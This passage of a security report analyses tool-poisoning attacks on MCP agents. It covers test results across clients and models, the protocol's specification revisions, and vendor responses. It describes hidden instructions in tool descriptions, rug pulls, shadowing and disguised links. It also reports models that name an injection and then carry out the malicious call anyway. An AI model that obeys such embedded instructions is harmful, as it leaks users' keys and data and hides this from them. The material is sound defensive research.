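No client was safe against all four attacks, but Huang and colleagues report in their conclusion that attacks on Claude Desktop had a success rate of 0%. Claude Desktop's partial grade for logging means the model did not call the logging tool automatically but could still call it if the user asked. In the *Log-To-Leak* experiments, Hu and colleagues got a similar logging attack to work in Claude Desktop with the same model, so different wording might have changed the grade.

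Huang and colleagues also looked for static checks, which automatically inspect a tool's description when the user registers the server. Five of the seven clients accepted obviously malicious descriptions without any check. The other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had partial checks, but neither scanned descriptions systematically.

When a client blocked an attack, it was often because the model refused to carry it out. Huang and colleagues attribute the blocked file reading in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to model refusals, and they give the same explanation for the four clients that blocked the remote script. They also say Cline has a detector that looks for known injection patterns, but the warning they quote from it, "I need to address an important security concern", reads more like a model's reply than a scanner's message.

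Some of the protection came from the clients. Huang and colleagues rated Gemini CLI and Claude Code safe from the phishing tool because they run in a text terminal, where the model could not disguise a link. The Continue client displayed the disguised link but showed its real address when the user hovered over it.

The remote-script results are hard to interpret. According to Huang and colleagues, Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", which suggests that the user may have asked for it. If so, the test measured whether the clients would carry out a dangerous request, and the poisoned description had little effect on the outcome. Both clients refused addresses on the domain attacker.com, but a real attacker would avoid this block by using a different domain name.

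### The claim that the client matters more

Huang and colleagues argue from these results that "client choice matters more than model choice", because the same model was safer in some clients than in others, but their data do not support this claim.

Cursor accounts for most of the difference between clients, but it ran an unspecified mixture of models, so its failures could come from Cursor, the models or both. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each got three safe grades and one partial. Cline's unsafe grade is not a clear exception, because Cline also ran a Grok model and the published results do not specify which model ran the script.

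A fair test would have run Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Cursor. Li and Gao ran a similar test with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their attacks succeeded in 13 of 15 runs in Cursor and 11 of 15 in Claude Desktop, and the version that misused the client's own tools succeeded every time in both. Huang and colleagues had rated Cursor the worst client and Claude Desktop one of the two best, but the two had similar results when they ran the same model.

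The claim is more reasonable as advice to users. Someone who installs Claude Desktop also gets a Claude model, so choosing that client largely settles the choice of model. Huang and colleagues themselves list the model's behaviour among their main findings and call it a "critical security layer".

### Tests of models released in 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models on 22–24 July 2026, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, all released that year. They ran 45 attacks on each model through 11 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

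Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned text. Shaikh and Montaruli planted a secret among the agent's files, gave the agent a harmless task and monitored a server that stood in for the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that carried out the malicious instruction, or if a request reached the stand-in server.

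Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The table shows the rate for ten of the models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newest Claude models were far more resistant than their predecessors, and they resisted differently from the models of 2025. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%), citing the poisoned description, compared with less than 3% for the best model in MCPTox. So more capable models are no longer easier to attack in general. The earlier pattern still held for Mistral, whose Large 3 model had twice the attack success rate of Large 2.

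In four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway.

The secret reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of the successful attacks in this study. The rate was low largely because of the experiment's design. About half of the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing on. A real attacker running such a server remotely would have received the data through the call itself.

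Low rates also do not prove that a model is safe. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the lowest rates in this study, but MCPTox attacks succeeded against it 70.9% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack, so a model might look safe because it used tools badly. The provider's content filter stopped 68 Claude Fable 5 runs before the model produced any output, and the study excluded these from the model's rate. The attacks came from published research, and developers may have trained newer models against them. Chinese or German instructions that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time across all models. Instructions in invisible characters, which Rehberger had used successfully against Claude in 2025, failed in all 209 attempts.

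*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) suggests a limit to what better models can achieve. It tests attacks on WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents, and compares newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with older ones (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Three attacks that depended on the wording of a description succeeded less often against the newer models, with average success rates falling from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17%. But two attacks that exploited the way WebMCP registers tools still worked 94% and 100% of the time. In such attacks, the software around the model presents the wrong tool as genuine, so the model has little evidence that anything is wrong.

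No public test appears to have tried poisoned tool descriptions on 2026 models inside finished products such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. The evaluation in which Claude Code resisted all 720 injection attempts comes closest, but it covered one client and one company's models. Frameworks are only a rough substitute for products. They pass descriptions to the model as clients do, but they lack a product's system prompt, and in Shaikh and Montaruli's test no one could refuse the agents' tool calls.

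### How much the surrounding software changes

Shaikh and Montaruli ran every model through the same frameworks, so they could also measure the frameworks' effect. In nine of the 12 set-ups, including OpenAI's interface without a framework, the success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. They found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any framework's code.

The three exceptions had technical causes. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it does not register two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 attacks reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still proposed it. At the other end, smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and Shaikh and Montaruli think this bypasses models' training to be careful with ordinary tool definitions.

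The effects on some models were larger than the averages show. Across the nine similar set-ups, the gap between a single model's best and worst results was typically about ten percentage points, but it was zero for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 and 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The choice of framework therefore matters more for a developer who uses a weaker model.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested whether a warning in the context could help models resist a malicious tool. Han gave three models, in three agent applications, an MCP tool that supposedly reported the computer's status. The tool's description was harmless and the harmful behaviour was in its code, so this was not tool poisoning in the usual sense. The warning told the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the code was unavailable. The warning cut the share of runs in which the model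 went along with the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%.

Han then added a false memory claiming that the user had already approved the tool, and the share rose again to 61.7%. The outcome depended on the model. GLM could still follow the warning, while the DeepSeek and MiniMax models gave more weight to the memory. A client maker can add such a warning to any conversation, but can't be sure it will work with every model the user selects.

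In their tests of poisoned descriptions, Li and Gao found that the model mattered more than the client, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that the model mattered more than the framework. This is partly because the clients and frameworks they tested behaved almost identically, passing descriptions on unchecked. The tests covered only existing software, so they don't show how much a better client could achieve.

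Shaikh and Montaruli tried one possible improvement, a scanner that inspects tool descriptions when the user connects a server. It checked for phrases typical of instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of those nine directed the model to use a different tool from the same server, which is normal in documentation. The scanner missed attacks in other languages, attacks phrased as policy statements and attacks outside the description, so it would be useful alongside a resistant model but would not adequately replace one.

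### How developers answered the reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports on tool poisoning and related weaknesses to the organisations behind MCP's official SDK, LangChain, AutoGen and Haystack. All five were rejected, for reasons that match the three views in this dispute.

The SDK's maintainers put the responsibility on the client and consider "host-side review of tool calls" to be the protection against rug pulls. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Shaikh and Montaruli take this to mean that LangChain leaves the problem to the model's provider.

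Microsoft, which develops AutoGen, answered that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. Haystack's developer, deepset, expected users to vet an outside server as they would any other external service, but promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

The replies are easier to defend for each product than for the whole system. A library that altered descriptions without telling anyone would cause other problems, and a developer who builds on LangChain can add a scanner. But if nobody adds one, the model is the only defence. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to prompt injection, and that any update to a model could change how well it resists.

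## What the specification's authors changed

The SDK maintainers who rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports relied on clients to review tool calls. The specification already recommended this review when Invariant Labs published its notification, but Cursor's approval dialog did not stop the attacks. MCP's maintainers have since published three revisions, dated 18 June 2025, 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026. They rewrote much of the protocol, especially the rules on access tokens, but barely changed the text on tool descriptions and approval. No revision requires a client to show the user a tool's description, or to ask again when the description changes.

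### The wording in force on 1 April 2025

The 26 March 2025 version of the specification was six days old when the notification appeared. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) gives the words "MUST" and "SHOULD" special meanings only when they are in capitals. A developer has to follow a MUST rule to comply. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, which a developer can set aside for a good reason.

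The sentence most relevant to tool poisoning is in the overview's principles on tool safety. It states, with a lower-case "should", that "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations should be considered untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server. The principle therefore covers, at least in general terms, a server that describes its tools dishonestly. But it doesn't explain how to handle an untrusted description. A client can't just discard it, because the model needs some description of what the tool does.

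The chapter on tools has a similar rule, but it covers only annotations, which are optional labels separate from a tool's description. An annotation can mark a tool as read-only, for example. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In the April experiments, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer put their attack instructions in the description, so this binding rule did not cover those instructions.

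The overview also states, again with a lower-case "must", that applications must obtain the user's explicit consent before they call any tool. The tools chapter recommends that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a call. Trail of Bits based its line jumping argument partly on the premise that MCP requires consent, but by the specification's own convention, MCP only recommended it.

Two of the chapter's other recommendations are directly relevant to the experiments. Clients SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, though a plain list of names would satisfy this. They SHOULD also show the user a call's inputs before sending them, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Cursor's dialog for the addition tool did not meet this second recommendation because it hid the SSH key. The WhatsApp case is less clear, because the dialog contained the whole message but the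 stolen part was beyond the edge of the window.

Clients SHOULD check a tool's results before they pass them to the model. The chapter has no matching advice for descriptions.

Most of the chapter's mandatory security requirements apply to servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. These rules help prevent careless mistakes by honest developers, but in tool poisoning the attacker writes the server and can ignore them. Clients could have stopped the April attacks, but the chapter's security rules for them were nearly all recommendations.

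This division of duties looks odd, since the architecture chapter gives the client most of the responsibility. Its design principles call for servers that are "extremely easy to build" and leave the complicated work to the client. The client is also supposed to enforce security boundaries and control any interaction between servers. Such interactions would include shadowing, but the chapter does not explain how a client should keep one server's description from affecting another server's tool.

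### The two revisions of 2025

The June revision came 11 weeks after the notification. The main security changes in Model Context Protocol's list concerned access tokens, credentials that let a program use a service on someone's behalf. Clients now had to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another.

This protection was useful and covers part of what Invariant Labs had called authentication hijacking. It would not have changed the results of the April experiments, which relied on access the user had legitimately given to Cursor and the trusted servers.

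Local servers also gained little from better token rules. Under the March 2025 version, programs that communicate over standard input and output SHOULD NOT follow the authorization rules and should instead take their credentials from the environment. Trail of Bits had found that these credentials are often stored in the same configuration file that was stolen in the addition tool attack.

Among other changes, the November revision of the Model Context Protocol added icons for tools, guidance on tool names and a way for servers to request permissions gradually. A server that had only needed to read a user's email would then have to request permission before it could send any. That could interrupt an attack that needs a permission the user has never granted. In the email experiment, however, the user was already sending an email, so the server would have had permission to send.

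Under the guidance on names, a tool's name SHOULD have at most 128 characters and contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. The tools chapter sets no comparable limit on the description, so a server's author could still write one of any length and include the invisible characters that Rehberger had used against Claude.

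The November version of the Model Context Protocol specification has the same wording as the March version on approval, displayed inputs and untrusted annotations. The June version presumably does too.

### The revision of July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and 12 minor changes in the July revision. None concerns the content of tool descriptions or the user's approval of them, but several affect how a client detects changes to a list of tools.

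A server MUST NOT vary its list of tools between connections. It may still return different tools to callers with different permissions, and the list may change over time. If honest servers follow the rule, two users with the same permissions should receive the same list at the same moment, and a difference would be suspicious. But each client receives only its own list, and a hostile author can break the rule. The fact-of-the-day server's author could also describe the switch on the second launch as an ordinary change over time.

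To reduce traffic, each list must now include the length of time a client can treat it as fresh, which is five minutes in the Model Context Protocol's example. A client that kept its copy for five minutes would also keep the old description for that long, and would then fetch the new one without being required to compare the two.

Clients must now subscribe to receive notifications of changes, and servers SHOULD send them to subscribers, but a malicious server can send none. After March 2025, tool definitions gained fields for a display title, icons and output format, but they still have no version number or fingerprint.

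The July text addresses one problem that Li and Gao found, in which Cursor ran the wrong server's `send_email` tool. A client that combines tools from several servers SHOULD now distinguish tools with the same name, for instance by adding a server identifier. It SHOULD NOT use the server's self-chosen name as that identifier, since two servers can choose the same one. This makes it harder for a malicious server to receive another server's calls, but a poisoned description can still change the inputs of a correctly routed call.

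The maintainers also deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server send requests to the client's model. Maloyan and Namiot had used it as one of their routes of attack. Sampling will keep working for at least 12 months, and the maintainers suggest that servers call a model provider directly instead.

The table compares the tools chapter in three versions.

| Subject | March 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
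|---|---|---|---|
| Treating annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted | Clients MUST | Clients MUST | Clients MUST |
| Having a person who can refuse a call | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Showing a call's inputs before sending them | Clients SHOULD | Clients SHOULD | Clients SHOULD |
| Notifying clients of a changed list | Servers that offer notifications SHOULD | Servers that offer notifications SHOULD | Servers that offer notifications SHOULD, if the client has subscribed |
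| Showing the user a tool's description | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Asking for approval again after a description changes | No rule | No rule | No rule |

A new rule requires clients that connect over HTTP to check part of a tool's definition. A server can now mark an input for copying into the header of a web request, where network equipment can read it. If the marking breaks certain formatting rules, the client MUST reject the tool and SHOULD log the reason. There is no similar rule for descriptions, possibly because a formatting error is much easier to define than a malicious sentence. But a client can display a description, or detect that it has changed, without judging its meaning.

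### The security best practices page

The June 2025 revision also introduced a page of security best practices. According to ForgeCode, the page covered four threats: token passthrough, confused deputy attacks, session hijacking and misuse of proxies. In token passthrough, a server accepts a token issued for something else and forwards it to another service. In session hijacking, an attacker takes over another user's connection.

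The current page is much longer but still mainly about authorization. It explains, for example, how an attacker might trick a client into sending a login code to the wrong place, and why a server should request as few permissions as possible. It has no section on tool poisoning. Its "confused deputy" section covers logins through a proxy server, whereas Willison uses the term more broadly for a model that misuses its access.

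The nearest topic is the compromise of local servers. If a client offers to install a local server with one click, Model Context Protocol requires it to do the following first:

- show the exact command that will start the server, without cutting any of it off
- identify the step as potentially dangerous
- obtain the user's explicit approval
- let the user cancel

The client SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox and warn about commands that touch sensitive locations such as the SSH key folder. A formal proposal on the same subject, "MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation", dates from 22 July 2025 and now has final status.

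These rules would help a user spot a malicious start command, but they would not have exposed the addition tool, whose start command could look ordinary. The rule against cutting off text addresses the weakness of Cursor's April dialogs, but it applies only to the start command. The authors have specified what a client must display before a user approves a start command, but they have not extended this requirement to the tool's description or raised the advice on inputs to a MUST.

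The page also warns server developers against silently changing what a permission means without giving it a new version. It has no equivalent warning about silently changing a tool description, which poses much the same problem.

### What the maintainers have written about trust

In March 2026, the maintainers discussed trust in servers more openly in a blog post about annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, had said when reviewing the original proposal that annotations would be very useful if a client could trust them, but asked what a client could do with one "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

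As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint that clients treat as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give it. The version of 26 March 2025 introduced annotations, so one of the protocol's creators had questioned the value of a server's statements about itself before Invariant Labs published anything.

The post acknowledges that a server can label a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. Annotations also don't make a model resist prompt injection, and the post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. A false label could make an attack easier, because some clients may skip the approval dialog for tools that a trusted server marks as read-only.

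The maintainers also acknowledge in the post that, in practice, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. In those clients, the one binding rule on the subject, which applies only to untrusted servers, does not protect users from a malicious server they have connected. Most of the April demonstrations involved such a server.

The same reasoning applies to tool descriptions, since the server's author writes them as well as the annotations. Descriptions are the harder problem because a client can use a tool while ignoring all its annotations, but not while ignoring its description.

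New annotations might help more when the server is trustworthy. The post discusses a possible label for tools that return untrusted content. If the genuine WhatsApp server put this label on `list_chats`, the client could require stricter approval for any message sent afterwards. That might have stopped the incoming-message attack of 9 April, if the stricter dialog had made the changed number obvious. It would not have affected the fact-of-the-day attack unless the user had also looked up chats, because a malicious server can omit any label that would trigger stricter approval.

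GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote one proposal for labels of this kind. An interest group on annotations, which includes people from Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, is considering it along with several other proposals. The group's Model Context Protocol page still lists the relationship between annotations, trust and human approval as an open question.

Neither Spahr-Summers nor MCP's other creator, David Soria Parra, appears to have commented publicly on the April 2025 disclosures. Soria Parra joined three other maintainers at a public discussion in New York in April 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's account of the discussion, *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), has a section on security but does not mention tool poisoning. Nick Cooper of OpenAI said security and authentication were among the most actively changing parts of the specification. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft added that "no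 one protocol is going to solve all security challenges", and the maintainers described gateways, policy systems and registries as further layers around MCP.

Cooper's remark fits the revisions if the emphasis is on authentication. The July 2026 version alone added or tightened several rules about which login service a client can trust with which credentials. These rules establish who is making a request and what they may do, neither of which was in doubt in the April experiments.

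### The Security Interest Group and the pending proposals

By October 2025 a community-led Security Interest Group was meeting every two weeks, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Security Interest Group* (2025). It received a formal charter on 13 June 2026, more than 14 months after the notification. Both of its facilitators, Den Delimarsky and Paul Carleton, work at Anthropic. The group examines threats and passes them to a working group or turns them into a formal proposal, but it can't change the specification.

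Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* covers changes to a tool after approval, which it calls "runtime drift". The charter leaves open whether such a change is a new version, a reason to seek approval again or a security event. In July 2026, the group's agenda listed the question of what a change notification means after approval as "Open", and nobody had taken charge of it. Fifteen months earlier, Invariant Labs had shown a server that changed its description after the first launch.

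The agenda had five other items. One was a draft proposal on how a server could prove its identity before a client uses it. Another concerned the identity of tools across servers, which is relevant to the `send_email` mix-up. None was specifically about tool descriptions that are malicious from the start, as in the addition-tool experiments, although the charter's general work on threats could cover them.

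By late November 2026 the maintainers had revised the group's charter. The Model Context Protocol page now describes the group as the first to receive security topics, which it checks and sends to whichever group is responsible. Its calls are now monthly. Runtime drift is still within its scope, but there appears to be no public decision on it.

In late November, the official list of Model Context Protocol proposals included 46 that were final or accepted. Judging by their titles, none concerns the integrity of tool descriptions or new approval after a description changes.

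Two proposals not on that list would come closer. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), proposal 1766 would require servers to publish a hash for every tool, so that clients could detect changes and keep to an approved version. It was still open on 1 May 2026. Because the server would publish the hashes, a malicious author could comply, as with signatures, and the client would still have to act on any change.

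The other, proposal 1763, would standardise interceptors, components that can inspect, alter or record MCP messages between client and server. An interceptor could, for example, block a description that had changed, as Trail of Bits' add-on does. According to WorkOS, the proposal was filed in November 2025 and now has its own working group, but remains a draft. MCP Hangar, a third-party project, reports that its software already provides the core of both proposals.

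A rule about what users see may also be harder to adopt because, since 2026, a proposal to change the standard has needed conformance tests before it can become final. A test program can easily check that a message contains a hash, but would have more trouble checking that a dialog displays a description in readable form.

The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, nearly two years after the notification. According to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), proposals normally have to be final two and a half months before a release, which would mean mid-January. Proposals that miss the deadline move to a later version, the first of which is planned for 28 September 2027.

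## What users can see when they approve a tool call

In April 2025 Cursor's users often could not tell a harmful call from a harmless one before they allowed it, because the dialog hid the call's inputs or let them run off the edge of the window. The view that users are at fault assumes that they can tell the difference. None of the four companies that Invariant Labs named in its notification (Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor) appears to have published a direct reply, so their responses have to be pieced together from documentation, product changes and answers to other reports. Microsoft, which the notification did not name, responded most fully.

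### Cursor's dialog up to spring 2026

In April 2025, Cursor's approval dialog already had an expanded view, but it left out the stolen SSH key. Cursor later offered a control meant to show more. As of 25 November 2026, its MCP documentation tells users to click an arrow next to the tool's name to see the call's arguments, or inputs. Cursor does not appear to have announced when it added this control or linked it to the disclosures.

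In *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, the main Cursor forum thread on the subject, the first poster recalled an earlier complaint that the approval dialog showed inputs incompletely and that users could only copy them. For at least one user, part of the April 2025 problem lasted into 2026.

Other faults affected the tool's name. In October 2025, *"MCP Tool" instead of the actual tool name* reported that Cursor 1.7.52 showed the label "MCP Tool" where the name should have been. Cursor's staff attributed this to a timing error. Ten days later the fault was still present in version 2.0.18. In *MCP Tool permission misses tool name*, staff advised users to wait a moment before approving, since the name usually appeared. Users who approved sooner did so without seeing the name. An early 2026 report, *Missing Tool Name in Agent Approval Dialog*, describes an approval dialog for a browser-control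 tool that showed neither the tool's name nor its inputs.

In version 2.4, the approve and deny buttons sometimes failed to appear. In *MCP Tool Stuck on "Waiting for Approval..." with no Approve option*, staff suggested switching to a mode that runs MCP calls in an isolated environment without asking for approval. This got people working again, but isolation does little against shadowing.

### The missing inputs in summer 2026

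Users reported that, from version 3.10, they could no longer see any of a call's inputs before approving it. The table is based on reports in the main forum thread. The dates are build dates, where users gave them.

| Version | Build date | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | Not given | Inputs no longer visible |
| 3.11.19 | 12 July 2026 | Details appeared only after the call had run |
| 3.12.17 | 17 July | A tool name and buttons, with no arrow to expand |
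| 3.13.25 | 28 July | Inputs still missing |
| 3.14.7 | 30 July | Inputs still missing |
| 3.15.6 | 6 August | Inputs still missing |
| 3.15.12 | 7 August, a nightly (early test) build | Inputs visible again |

Several of the people affected used `execute_sql`, a tool from the database service Supabase that runs whatever command the model writes. The same tool can look up one customer or delete every customer, so users can tell almost nothing about the risk from its name. One user had set the server to read-only and could not imagine allowing changes without being able to review them first. Another said the remaining options were to "approve and pray" or to refuse the call and ask the agent what it had planned.

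Cursor's staff called the fault "a known regression, not intended" in *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, and confirmed in *Reading content of mcp tool calls* that the inputs "aren't shown at all" on the approval prompt. One user had tried a setting named "Detailed", but it only changed how Cursor grouped completed calls. When version 3.14 still had the fault, staff acknowledged that the documentation described a missing control and said they had no timeline for a fix.

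In the meantime, staff advised users to keep risky tools off the "Always Run" setting, limit servers to read-only access where possible, and have the agent state the exact inputs in the chat before each call. Stating the inputs can help catch accidental errors by the model, but it is a poor defence against tool poisoning because the attacker's text can also instruct the model to keep quiet, as it did in both of Invariant Labs' first experiments. An approval dialog is useful largely because the client fills it in from the actual call, not from the model's description of it.

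Some users got longer approval prompts that gave them no more evidence for judging the call. Cursor 3.6 introduced Auto-review, a mode in which a classifier model flags risky calls for the user's attention. One user wanted to check the contents of a document the agent was about to create, but the prompt showed only the classifier's summary that the call would create a document and had a side effect.

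Users objected to Cursor treating this as an interface bug, and several called it a security issue. Their objection was reasonable, because for about a month the dialog showed them less than the one Invariant Labs had criticised, which displayed part of the input when expanded. None of the reports mentions an attack that exploited the missing information.

The fix was first reported in a nightly build, which most people do not use. By 12 August the stable version was 3.15.19, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026), so the fix presumably reached other users within days. The late November documentation again matches what users should see, but it also described the arrow when it was missing, so it is not proof that the control works. Cursor does not appear to have announced any further change to the dialog by early December 2026.

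### What Cursor asks about by default

Seeing a tool call's input helps users only if Cursor asks before making the call. Cursor's *Agent Security*, as it stood in September 2026, says users approve each connection to an MCP server and then each tool call, unless the tool is on their allowlist. But *MCP integrations*, also from Cursor, says Auto-review is the default from version 3.6, which VibeCodeHQ's *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review* dates to 29 May 2026. In that mode, allowlisted tools run immediately and a classifier handles the rest. A user who read only *Agent Security* would expect more prompts than Cursor shows.

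Cursor calls these modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". It lets the agent read files without approval, although users can exclude particular files. In the addition-tool attack, Cursor had already read the SSH key when the dialog appeared. Cursor states on its security page that actions that could expose sensitive data need explicit approval, but does not specify whether this includes opening a private key.

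The MCP documentation advises users to install servers only from trusted developers, restrict the API keys they provide, and review the source code for critical integrations. It does not warn that a tool's description may contain instructions for the model. A user could follow the advice on API keys and still not know that a tool they never use might redirect their email.

### Anthropic's warnings and its threat model

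Anthropic made its clearest public statement about approval in reply to a different report, from the security company LayerX. LayerX found that instructions in a calendar event could lead a Claude Desktop extension to run an attacker's code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic declined to act and replied that the flaw fell outside its threat model because users configure local MCP servers themselves and grant them permissions.

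Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the Claude Code trust dialog, but it is weaker here because a stranger could write the calendar event, even though the user chose the extension. Permission to use a calendar is weak evidence that the user wants to run code that arrived in an invitation.

As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* includes a highlighted warning that users should verify they trust each server before connecting it, and that servers which fetch outside content can expose them to prompt injection. The point about outside content fits the WhatsApp message attack well, but a poisoned tool description needs no outside content because the server's author wrote it. The same documentation directs users to "reviewed" connectors in Anthropic's directory. Users could easily take "reviewed" to mean more than it does, because Anthropic's review is not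 a security audit.

Before version 2.1.196 of Anthropic's Claude Code, a downloaded repository could approve its own servers for the commands that list and check a project's servers. Those commands now ignore approvals stored in the repository until the user trusts the folder. The change would not have helped the victims in Adversa AI's demonstration, because they had accepted the trust dialog, and it does not affect what a dialog displays.

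Users can be misled even when a client displays a tool's description. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (Trail of Bits, April 2025) reported that Claude Code 0.2.76 did not filter tool descriptions for the control codes that change colours or move the cursor in a text terminal. An attacker can use these codes to disguise malicious instructions.

### ChatGPT's developer mode

In September 2025 OpenAI added a "developer mode" to ChatGPT that let it use all MCP tools, including those that change data. In a launch warning quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*, OpenAI called the mode "powerful but dangerous" and told developers to watch for prompt injection and for malicious servers that try to steal information. This warning is blunter than anything in Cursor's MCP documentation.

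Willison doubted that the warnings would have much effect. "We all know how much attention people pay to those," he wrote in the Hacker News thread *ChatGPT Developer Mode*. He was confident that most people experimenting with MCP did not fully understand prompt injection.

ChatGPT's interface provides much of what Cursor's lacked. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, users can expand every tool call to see the complete input and output in JSON, a structured text format. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a "write action", a call that changes or sends something. It treats a tool as a write action unless the server has labelled it read-only.

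Missing labels therefore lead to more prompts, which is the safer choice. MCP's maintainers acknowledge that a server can also supply false labels, which lead to fewer prompts.

Even an accurate read-only label can mislead users. The addition tool only returned a sum, so its author could truthfully have called it read-only. In ChatGPT, the description of such a tool might cause the model to send it private text from the conversation. If ChatGPT accepted the label, the user could inspect the stolen text only after it had been sent.

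OpenAI also divides the security work between administrators, developers and users. Its *App Security Whitepaper* tells administrators to monitor for prompt injection in developer mode, and each user has to link their own account before using a custom app. Its *Security & Privacy* recommends that tool developers assume malicious input will reach the server and use ChatGPT's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. This is good advice for honest developers, but an attacker who writes a server can ignore it.

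### Zapier's control over its own tools

Zapier mainly supplies tools to other companies' clients, so it doesn't control most of the approval dialogs its users see. It tries to prevent tool poisoning by controlling the tools instead. As of August 2026, Zapier says in its documentation that users cannot import third-party tools and that it owns all the tools, "which prevents tool poisoning". Customers can build private integrations, such as one for an in-house application, and turn them into tools.

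The claim is reasonable for descriptions that Zapier writes, if nobody tampers with them. It does not cover shadowing, because a malicious server connected to the same client could still redirect email sent through Zapier.

Zapier keeps a history of tool calls that users can review, and account administrators can see every member's records. Someone who checked the history might find the redirected email, but only after Zapier had sent it.

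### Microsoft's acceptance of the problem

On 28 April 2025, four weeks after the notification, Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* acknowledged that malicious servers could expose customer data in ways organisations did not expect. It described tool poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection and also covered rug pulls. It noted that such weaknesses were not new but did not dismiss them for that reason. Den Delimarsky, now a facilitator of MCP's Security Interest Group, was one of the post's two authors.

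Microsoft recommended two defences. The first was its own product, Prompt Shields, which looks for malicious instructions in outside text and can mark that text as suspect for the model. The second was supply-chain security, which means checking components before use and allowing only approved ones. Microsoft gave no detection rates in its post. It said that users cannot see the malicious instructions, but it did not include Invariant Labs' earlier proposal that clients display them.

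In a July 2025 account of how it defends against indirect prompt injection, Microsoft called its Prompt Shields filter a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail. Microsoft also described a marking technique called Spotlighting, in which the application puts symbols around or between the words of an outside document, or encodes the whole text, and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it. This suits a web page that the model only has to summarise, but it is harder to apply to a tool description because the model is meant to follow part of it.

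Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent when it cannot adequately detect or limit an attack, and it concedes that this makes the product less convenient. It gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which drafts an email that the user must approve and send. This is a much better form of consent than Cursor offered in April 2025, because the user sees the message as they would any other email. In an MCP dialog, users have to review a set of named inputs, some of which they may never have seen before.

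By 30 June 2026, Microsoft no longer expected the person using the agent to catch a poisoned description. In a post, its incident response team described a finance department whose agent used an outside tool to check suppliers' bank details. Hidden instructions in the tool's description made the agent attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to its request. The analyst who had asked a routine question about a supplier got a plausible answer, with no sign that anything else had happened.

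Microsoft advised organisations to "treat tool descriptions as system prompts", meaning that they should review them as carefully as the instructions they write for the agent. It also recommended software that inspects a call's inputs and blocks sensitive data, with human approval for high-impact actions such as sharing files outside the company. Having security staff and automated checks review this material is more realistic than expecting an analyst to do it during an invoice query, but someone who installs Cursor at home has no security staff.

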